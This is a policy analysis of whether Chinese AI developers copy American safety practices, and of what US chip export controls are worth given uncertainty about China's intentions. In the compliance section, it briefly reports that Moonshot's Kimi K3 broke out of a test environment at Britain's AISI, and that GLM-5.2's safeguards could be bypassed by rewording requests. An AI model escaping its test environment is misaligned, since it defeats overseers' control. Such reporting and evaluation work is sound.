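Publishing a safety method lets Chinese developers use it, but Americans can't require them to. Chinese developers or regulators sometimes adopt an American practice without any agreement between the governments, which could make almost any domestic measure more valuable. For example, if Chinese companies adopted a test that catches dangerous American models, it would help protect Americans from dangerous Chinese models too.

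### How a practice travels

American developers publish frameworks describing how they manage severe risks. In December 2024, *Towards AI-45° Law*, a paper by researchers in Shanghai, proposed a "yellow line", a level of ability at which a model needs stricter testing. The researchers wanted it to "complement and extend" policies such as Anthropic's, which makes this borrowing unusually easy to trace.

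Foreign markets give Chinese companies a commercial reason to adopt American safety practices. Z.ai already sells its models through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. European law is probably a stronger incentive than American customers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable models. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice that calls for much the same kind of framework that American companies write.

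Technical standards are a less politically sensitive way to spread ideas, because a company can follow an international standard without seeming to follow Washington. For example, the risk framework that Z.ai helped write in November 2026 draws on an international standard for identifying risks.

People who change jobs also carry practices with them. Yao Shunyu worked at OpenAI before he became Tencent's chief AI scientist. In November 2026 he told an audience in Hong Kong that models' hacking ability, "and soon the bio ability", would become great enough to do harm. That month Tencent released a model that it had deliberately made worse at hacking. Yao may have influenced that decision, but nobody has said so. Qian's figures suggest that moves like his are the exception, since most Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions stay there.

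Chinese regulators and their advisers also study foreign rules. In November 2025 a research institute under China's industry ministry tested fifteen programming models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and judged two of them high-risk. Its report discussed risk frameworks from the EU, Britain and the leading developers, according to Zhang and colleagues.

### What Chinese texts copied and what they left out

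The United States had little influence on China's first binding rules for chatbots. Since August 2023, companies offering AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They must show, among other things, that the models uphold "core socialist values" and do not discriminate. An official standard from April 2025 sets out tests for 31 categories of risk, from political content to unreliable service. The United States has never required anything similar. Zhang and colleagues note that the Chinese rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. But the rules give officials a checkpoint before release, and adding a test for help with biological weapons to it would be easier than creating a compulsory checkpoint in the United States.

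The national AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee and China's computer emergency team published in September 2024 and updated a year later, comes closer to American concerns. It covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and the misuse of open-source models. SB 53 lists nearly the same dangers, but California passed it a year after the framework's first version, so the Chinese list cannot have come from it. More likely, both drew on the same international discussion. The framework is nonbinding guidance. It also lacks the central part of an American company's policy, a list of abilities that would oblige the developer to take particular precautions. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require such policies.

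Better evidence of copying comes from the AI Safety Commitments that seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024. Seven months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies had made similar promises, but Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among them. Singer (2025) compared the two texts in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* and concluded that the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. Both promise tests in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, openness about what models can do, and teams responsible for safety, and some of the wording is identical.

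The Chinese companies added promises about data security and open-source models but left out the main commitments in the Seoul text, which were to set red lines for dangerous abilities and say what they would do if a model crossed one. Singer suspects that red lines looked too restrictive while the government was trying to show that it welcomed AI. A revised version, launched in July 2025 at a meeting convened by CnAISDA, added a promise to assess the misuse of AI "in frontier fields", which could mean biology or hacking.

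Red lines did appear that month, in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. Under the framework, a model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a red line may face limits on development or release. Anthropic's policy has a similar structure. The framework also recommends two American sets of biology questions for testing models. But an American company's policy is a promise about its own models, whereas the Shanghai framework is a voluntary template for other companies.

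The newest text, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), adapts American practice more than it copies it. In this joint work by Concordia AI and Z.ai from November 2026, Tse and colleagues reviewed the Shanghai framework for precautions that fail once a developer publishes a model's weights. Because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model after people have downloaded it, they want developers of open-weight models to act at lower levels of dangerous ability. They left loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

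### The draft export ban and weaker hacking ability

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The law firm Akin summarises the draft in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Companies could not export AI technology that writes malicious code, evades detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They would need a licence to export advanced AI tools for finding software flaws. The weights and source code of a large model would also need one if the model passed any of three thresholds:

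- at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use

China's Commerce Ministry said it had consulted international practice, and its threshold of 10²⁶ operations also appears in Biden's 2023 executive order and California's SB 53, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Trump had cancelled Biden's order long before the Chinese rules appeared. In California the threshold helps determine who must publish safety documents, while in China it would determine who needs an export licence. No Chinese developer would reach it yet, because the largest Chinese training runs have used about a fifth as much computing. China's threshold for parameters, which has no counterpart in the two American texts, would cover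 four existing models.

Soon afterwards, several Chinese companies released models with weaker offensive hacking abilities. Ding and Anderson named Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot in a November Bloomberg story. Alibaba also kept the weights of its newest Qwen model private.

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, it said it had removed hacking material from the training data and from the exercises the model practised on, but kept general programming. It said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the cuts, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered model failed twice as often, but still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company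 has verified the figures.

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November after filtering its training data to remove material on breaking into systems and taking software apart, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Tencent also promised to publish system cards, the documents on a model's abilities and risks that American developers routinely issue.

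### Whether this is emulation

The published draft probably did not cause Moonshot's cuts. Moonshot announced them about a week after the draft came out, which is too little time to filter the data for a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters and retrain it. Z.ai's decision to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3, which Axios reported in August, came two months before the draft.

Private pressure from officials could still explain both decisions. By early July, officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos was one reason for the officials' concern.

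Four explanations compete, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | Companies use methods that American developers used first | Z.ai warned organisations about flaws before publishing GLM-5.3, much as Anthropic's Glasswing partners got a head start | No company is known to have credited an American model for the cuts |
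| State control of strategic technology | Companies keep strong hacking models for users in China | The draft also restricts solar technology and translation of minority languages | Moonshot and Tencent weakened the models that Chinese users get too |
| Commercial interest | Companies advertise restraint to foreign buyers and governments | American officials threatened sanctions in July | Weaker hacking ability also makes a model less useful to security firms |
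| Same danger, same answer | Restraint follows attacks, wherever they happen | Hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries | Chinese developers kept publishing strong models for months after Mythos |

Charles Li, chief analyst at the security research group TeamT5, favours the second explanation. He told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly treats hacking ability as a strategic asset. This explanation also fits the argument Singer and Sheehan (2025) make in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how leaders judge China's technological position and economy. Chinese models gained on American ones in the summer of 2026, so this pattern would predict tighter rules that autumn even without American safety frameworks.

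But Beijing seems to want a say in what leaves the country more than it wants to stop exports. Six days after the draft appeared, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had won approval for global use, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public, including open-source releases, and foreigners could still use a restricted model over the internet without a licence.

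Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote in July that sanctions on Chinese AI companies "will be on the table", according to Lawfare. He was reacting to strong open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot. If sanctioned, either company could lose foreign customers and suppliers, which gives both a good commercial reason to look responsible. Keeping weights private, as Alibaba did, also lets a company charge for access.

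The fourth explanation is hard to separate from emulation because American developers faced the danger first. Anthropic responded by limiting who could use Mythos, which a company that publishes its weights cannot do. Removing hacking data from training suits such a company better, but that method also had an American precedent. In 2025, OpenAI filtered material on biological and chemical weapons from the training data of its open-weight model gpt-oss.

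Three kinds of evidence would help show why Chinese companies filter out hacking data. The first is who receives the unfiltered models. Moonshot built at least one, and if Chinese agencies or security companies received it, the case for strategic control would be much stronger. The second is whether companies also filter out dangerous biological data. None of the AI items that Akin lists from the draft deals with biological weapons, so a company that did this would be going beyond the draft's requirements. Tencent says it takes the biological risk seriously, but filtering the data would be stronger evidence than a press release. The third is whether the filtering continues if the ministries drop the draft and Washington stops threatening sanctions. Companies acting under pressure would probably restore the hacking data, while companies that fear the danger would probably keep it out.

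On present evidence, imitation of American practice explains the vocabulary and structure of the 2024 and 2025 texts well. It is a much weaker explanation for the 2026 cuts, which official pressure and fear of sanctions could have produced without any American example.

### The sceptical case, and the record on compliance

Even if Chinese organisations borrow American safety documents, a sceptic can doubt that this makes their models safer. American frameworks assume that a developer controls its model after release, but most of China's leading developers, as ChinaTalk notes, publish their weights and so give up that control. The frameworks also rely on outsiders to hold companies to their commitments. In the United States, the Midas Project could publicly accuse OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and an attorney general could in principle fine the company. A Chinese company answers mainly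 to officials, who may care more about political content than about safety. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that Chinese officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they evidently did not consider the open distribution of those models an unacceptable risk.

Voluntary promises in China can become law. Singer notes that the industry alliance behind the December 2024 commitments also organised an earlier pledge that became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He adds that an idea lasts longer in Chinese policy if officials can trace it to Chinese roots. A Chinese rewrite of a Western text may therefore be how the practice takes hold, even though it looks like evasion to outsiders.

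Published tests give some evidence of real effort. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory reported tests of frontier models in seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research, but most reached the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The laboratory published this unwelcome result, though a research institute's tests don't commit any company to anything. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results.

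There is less evidence about safety staff. Three Z.ai employees helped write the open-weight framework, so the company has at least a few people working on the subject. It is unclear whether they could stop a release. The December 2024 signatories promised to create safety teams, but the number of people on those teams would be better evidence than the promise.

Chinese developers' record is weakest in how their released models behave. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Two years later it released GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI had found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, so its safeguards seem to depend more on a request's wording than on its substance.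 Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at Britain's AISI, though it did not attack anyone else's website. American models did worse that summer, so the escape is weak evidence about Chinese developers in particular.

After these models, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, and Moonshot filtered the training data for its next one. Promises made in 2024 had little visible effect until the models became dangerous. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, called removing hacking data a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". Someone with enough chips could train hacking skills back into a downloaded model.

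### What emulation adds to the no-regret test

When Chinese developers copy an American safety practice, the benefit to Americans belongs in $D_r$, the part of a measure's value that depends on China. If $a_r$ is the chance that they copy the practice under reading $r$, and $G$ is the gain to Americans if they do, copying adds $a_r G$ to $D_r$. A sincere partner would have a high $a_r$. A fast follower would copy the practices that make a product dependable or reassure foreign buyers, and might skip the rest. An instrumental rival could copy the wording and ignore the substance, and then $G$ would be close to zero even if $a_r$ were high.

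A no-regret measure has to be worthwhile even if China never copies it ($a_r$ set to zero). The accident drill in the invented example at the start meets this test. A measure that loses 1 at home and gains 2 if China copies it would look worthwhile to anyone who trusted China to do so, but it would fail if China ignored it. The record so far is no reason to relax this rule. Chinese companies signed promises similar to the Seoul commitments seven months after Seoul, but they left out the red lines, and nearly two more years passed before several of the companies visibly weakened a dangerous ability in their models.

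Chinese emulation of American practice can also make Americans worse off. If Chinese companies copy American secrecy along with American caution, as Alibaba may have done with Qwen, CAISI loses its chance to test their models, and American companies that build on those models lose a cheap supply. But criminals would also have fewer strong hacking models to download. The net effect depends on how dangerous the withheld models are, which is harder to judge when outsiders can't test them.

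American officials can make copying more likely with very little effort. Specific thresholds and published test methods are more useful to a foreign regulator than a vague promise to manage risk, because a number such as 10²⁶ is easy to copy exactly. Officials should also avoid presenting a safety rule as a victory over China. If Singer is right about the need for Chinese roots, a regulator in Beijing will find the rule easier to adopt when nobody in Washington is claiming credit for it.

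## Chip export controls and their dependence on Chinese intentions

For four years the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Chinese developers can't copy these chips, though they can copy an American safety framework for almost nothing. The export controls have very little benefit at home, so nearly all of their value is in $D_r$, the part that depends on China.

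### What the controls restrict

American officials measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it calculates with. The most densely built chips need an export licence if their TPP is above 1,600. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800. The controls also cover high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and the machines that make processors and memory. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced of these machines, and according to 80,000 Hours the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019.

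Chip limits constrain AI models mainly by slowing developers down. A cluster of 50,000 chips could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days, but 750 chips of the same speed would need more than four years. Developers use much of their computing power for experiments, so a laboratory that is short of chips tries fewer ideas. It can also run fewer copies of a good model for customers or for its own research. Better training methods and distillation partly make up for the shortage.

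### Four years of rules

The Biden administration introduced the first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and tightened the thresholds a year later. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). In January 2025 it required chip factories to check their customers more carefully, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers, but the Trump administration never enforced that rule. In April 2025 Trump's officials stopped sales of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip made for China. They later agreed to license it, and in December Trump allowed sales of the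 much stronger H200. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company based in China, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also repeals the Diffusion Rule and requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the risk of diversion is high.

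Since January 2026, US officials have decided on H200 sales to China case by case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), China may receive at most half as many chips as American customers do, an outside laboratory in the United States must test them, and the government collects a 25 percent tariff. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that officials approved nearly 880,000 chips, including similar ones from AMD. Alibaba got permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted.

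The vetting looks weak. More than 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies on a Pentagon list of firms linked to China's military. The New York Times found an empty building at the listed address of another approved buyer, New Matrix, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. In Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, an Nvidia spokesperson said that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions.

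Beijing then blocked most of the chips itself. In July Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August China let in the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under its own case-by-case licences, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in the quarter to October, then said on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

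Smuggling has probably brought China more computing power than licensed sales have. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the 660,000, and the rest is an inference about undetected smuggling.

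Enforcement has been limited but sometimes effective. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander put the BIS enforcement budget at about $50 million a year. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries. Members of Congress are asking Kessler whether Nvidia interfered in a smuggling investigation.

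### How large the American advantage is

The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that the United States would obtain 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if the controls worked perfectly, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and about twice as much if American companies could sell freely. People who favour the controls often cite these figures as comparisons of the total computing power each country would have, but the figures leave out what each country already had.

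The Institute expected American companies to produce chips equivalent to 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300, its best chip at the time, and American customers to take three quarters of them, or 5.17 million. It expected China to make the equivalent of 167,000, so American customers would get 31 times as many. If smugglers also brought 4 percent of American output, or 276,000, into China, China would have 443,000 and the ratio would fall to 11.7. It would be 11.2 if the smuggled chips would otherwise have gone to American and allied customers.

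The "free sales" figure refers to the B30A, a halved version of the B300 that Trump declined to release. The Institute's December 2025 paper, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, repeats the analysis for the H200. Its ranges are wide because nobody knew how much American companies would use a feature of the newest chips that speeds up calculations on numbers stored in very few bits.

The last column of the table converts each ratio into the lead, in months, that computing power alone would eventually give the United States if the ratio lasted for years. The conversion uses the rate implied by the 80,000 Hours figures of 16-fold and 13 months.

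| Scenario for 2026 | American computing power obtained, as a multiple of China's | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling (October estimate) | 31 | 16 |
| No sales, no smuggling (December estimate) | 21 to 49 | 14 to 18 |
| No sales, 4 percent smuggled | 11 to 12 | 11 |
| B30A sales at China's pre-2022 share of Nvidia's revenue | 3.3 to 4.0 | 6 |
| B30A sales with heavy stockpiling | 1.7 to 2.4 | 3 to 4 |
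| Unlimited H200 sales | 1.2 to 6.7 | 1 to 9 |

Other estimates fit these reasonably well, given what each one counts. Epoch's middle figure for smuggling is close to the roughly 700,000 H100s that the Institute's 4 percent implies for 2024 and 2025 together. According to 80,000 Hours, American companies now make about 50 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, and the Institute's production figures give 41. The ratio of 16 compares the total computing power each country has. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecast only a threefold American advantage at the end of 2025, with 14.3 million AI chips to China's 4.6 million, but it counts chips, and the American ones are better on average.

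None of the Institute's scenarios for sales came true. If China had received all 880,000 approved chips, and each was about as powerful as an H100, they would have added the equivalent of about 230,000 B300s. With smuggling at 4 percent, the American advantage would have fallen from 11.7 to about 8, which would have shortened the American lead by roughly two months. Alexander estimates that a package of safety rules would shorten it by only three to six days.

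### Huawei's output and China's models

China's own chips have not filled the gap. The Institute expected Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to make between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, or 1 to 2 percent of American output. Estimates the Institute cites suggest that only 5 to 20 percent of the processors made for Huawei's AI chips work, compared with perhaps 60 to 80 percent for Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek researchers found Huawei's Ascend 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100.

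Memory is probably the tightest limit on Huawei's AI chip production. China's main producer was expected to make enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for about 275,000 Huawei AI chips, but only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips this year used Chinese-made memory. The rest used stockpiles, smuggled memory or slower substitutes. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts are known to have taken apart by late 2025 contained processors made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea. Some of Huawei's apparent progress therefore came from supplies it bought before the rules tightened.

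The Institute favours tighter controls, and its forecasts are now a year old. In one forecast that the Institute itself cites, production of processors for Huawei grows 2.75-fold during 2026. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also finds Chinese hardware closing the gap on several measures, although Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia.

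Chinese models have done much better than Chinese chips, so the controls have not kept Chinese developers from building strong models. But the controls seem to have limited the size of Chinese training runs, none of which has yet reached 10²⁶ operations. About two thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027, so the strength of Chinese models is better evidence of gaps in the controls than of Chinese independence. This year Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that are sold for gaming and design and fall just below the export limits.

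### Why the sign of the value can change

If China is an instrumental rival, chip export controls preserve a US lead, and American developers can use some of it to work more carefully. If China is a sincere partner, that lead is worth much less, and the controls reduce US sales, give Beijing a grievance to raise at every safety meeting, and encourage Chinese companies to buy from Huawei. If China is a fast follower, the value of the controls falls in between. They slow its adoption of AI, because it needs chips to run models in factories and offices, but they also leave that market to Chinese suppliers.

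Suppose the controls are worth $G$ if China is a rival and cost $L$ if it is a partner. They are then worthwhile on average if the chance that China is a rival exceeds

$\dfrac{L}{G + L}$

A 14 percent chance is enough to justify the controls if $L$ is a sixth of $G$, but it takes 50 percent if $L$ equals $G$. It can therefore be reasonable to support the controls while very unsure of China's intentions, but the controls fail the no-regret test whenever $L$ is above zero.

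This calculation assumes that $G$ is positive, which is also uncertain. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, when every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead and $e$ is the enmity between the teams. Controls raise $\Delta$, but they may also raise $e$. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so safety is 0.6. If controls increase the lead to 0.4 and enmity to 0.6, safety rises to 0.67. If the lead rises to 0.4 but enmity rises to 0.8, safety falls to 0.5, and the controls have made the race more dangerous even though China was already a rival.

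### The case for controls as a hedge

Supporters can reply that $L$ is small. American companies are short of chips, so somebody else usually buys whatever China can't. Licensed chips sold to China made up only about 2.2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October. The new rule on rented chips could cost Nvidia more. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it would cut next year's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion, or 10 to 14 percent of a year's revenue at the current rate, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the backlog of orders meant that the rule would not affect total revenue. She had good reason to reassure investors, but Nvidia had also lobbied for sales to China, so it had little reason to play down the cost of losing them.

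Controls are also easier to reverse than sales. If China turns out to be sincere, officials can grant licences within months. But exported chips can't be recalled, and developers have typically used each generation of chips to train leading models for about four years. Waiting therefore has some value while the evidence about China is this unclear.

Alexander disputes the claim that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American ones. China has long wanted to make its own chips, and he can think of no case in which access to American technology persuaded it to stop. This year's events support him, because Washington offered H200 chips and Beijing kept most of them out to protect its own industry. China also set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 export controls.

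Nor have the controls ended talks. The Shenzhen summit went ahead three days after BIS released the rule on rented chips.

### The case that controls make the race worse

The 2025 Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes most of the arguments against the controls. It puts the cost to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and predicts that the damage to companies' research budgets will grow. China retaliated with limits on rare earths and other minerals that American factories need. The essay also argues that global safety rules can't work without China, and that China won't join them while the United States is trying to hold back Chinese industry.

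Its most serious argument concerns Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the best American AI chips. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were about to reach a decisive form of AI with chips that China could not buy, they might move against Taiwan when they otherwise would not. Either government might also consider attacking the other's data centres. The danger exists even if China is insincere, because a ruthless and frightened rival would be the most likely to take such steps.

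The claim that controls would preclude cooperation has held up badly, because the governments have since set up a channel for AI incidents with the controls still in force, though cooperation could have gone further without them. Retaliation is a current threat. After the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures, and the suspension of China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. In October the director of a cyberspace governance institute at Fudan University wrote in the Global Times that pressure makes China build up its own technology, which Washington then treats as a new threat and answers with more restrictions. The Global Times is the state tabloid that mocked the slowdown debate, but such a cycle could raise $e$.

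Export controls have probably pushed Chinese companies toward self-reliance, as critics argue, but probably not the government. Chinese officials already wanted domestic chips before 2022, while companies like Alibaba preferred Nvidia's. A company that can't count on American supplies has a reason to put up with Huawei's faulty software and help improve it. Nobody can measure how much this has sped up Chinese chip development, but Huawei's output is only 1 to 2 percent of America's, so the effect on the US-China balance so far must be small. It could be much larger in the 2030s, when Alexander expects China to overcome its chip shortage.

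Both sides should also take one doubt about $G$ seriously. A lead improves safety only if Americans use part of it, and Qian suspects that no lead will ever seem large enough for that. If they race with a bigger lead instead, the controls may still have military value but do little for safety.

### Some parts depend on China less than others

"Export controls" covers several policies, and someone unsure about China could support some and reject others.

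**Enforcement against smuggling** is the easiest measure to support and, at worst, a low-regret one. Even if the controls are a mistake, better enforcement need not make it worse, because a government that wants to sell more chips to a friendly China can issue more licences, with conditions on who uses them. Smuggling takes that choice away, and it can also supply Russia, Iran or North Korea, which the November rule covers too. Stopping all the smuggling in Epoch's middle estimate would have left China with a third less computing power, equivalent to about two months by the conversion in the table. Doubling the enforcement budget would cost about $50 million, roughly what Nvidia's licensed sales to China brought in every two days last quarter.

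**Location checks** depend on China even less. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends a chip a message that only that chip can sign, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out the Chinese mainland. The check doesn't reveal what the chip is calculating. Alexander points out that the same technology could help to monitor an international pause, so it may be even more useful if China cooperates. However, engineers must secure the feature against attackers, and foreign buyers may suspect that it hides a way to switch their chips off. Beijing raised that kind of worry about the H20 in 2025.

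A location check can't detect that a data centre in Malaysia is renting its chips to a Chinese company, because the chips are where they should be. According to 80,000 Hours, rental has been China's biggest source of American computing power. Renting is also easier to undo than a sale, because the owner can cut off a customer overnight. If Washington wanted to offer a cooperative China more computing power, renting it out would be the safest way. The November rule would allow this because it requires a licence rather than banning the trade outright, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses. The rule's effect will depend more on how officials use those licences than on its text.

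Whether the United States should end chip sales to China altogether depends heavily, in principle, on China's intentions, because a ban would give up both revenue and a concession that Washington could offer in negotiations. At the moment, a formal ban would add almost nothing to the US lead, since Beijing is blocking the chips and Nvidia has stopped shipping them, and it would offend Beijing again. The case for a ban would be stronger if China started buying in quantity.

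Equipment controls have the largest stakes whether China is a rival or a sincere partner. The Institute for Progress wants the United States and its allies to stop selling China the less advanced ASML machines that can still make AI processors and memory. It cites an analyst who doubts that China can replace them within ten years. If China is a rival, a ban would probably do more than any limit on chips, because it would hold down China's output for a decade. If China is a sincere partner, the ban would be the hardest measure to forgive, since it restricts what the country can make as well as what it can buy. It would also be the hardest to reverse, because an American offer to resume sales would be worth much less once China had spent years building its own machines.
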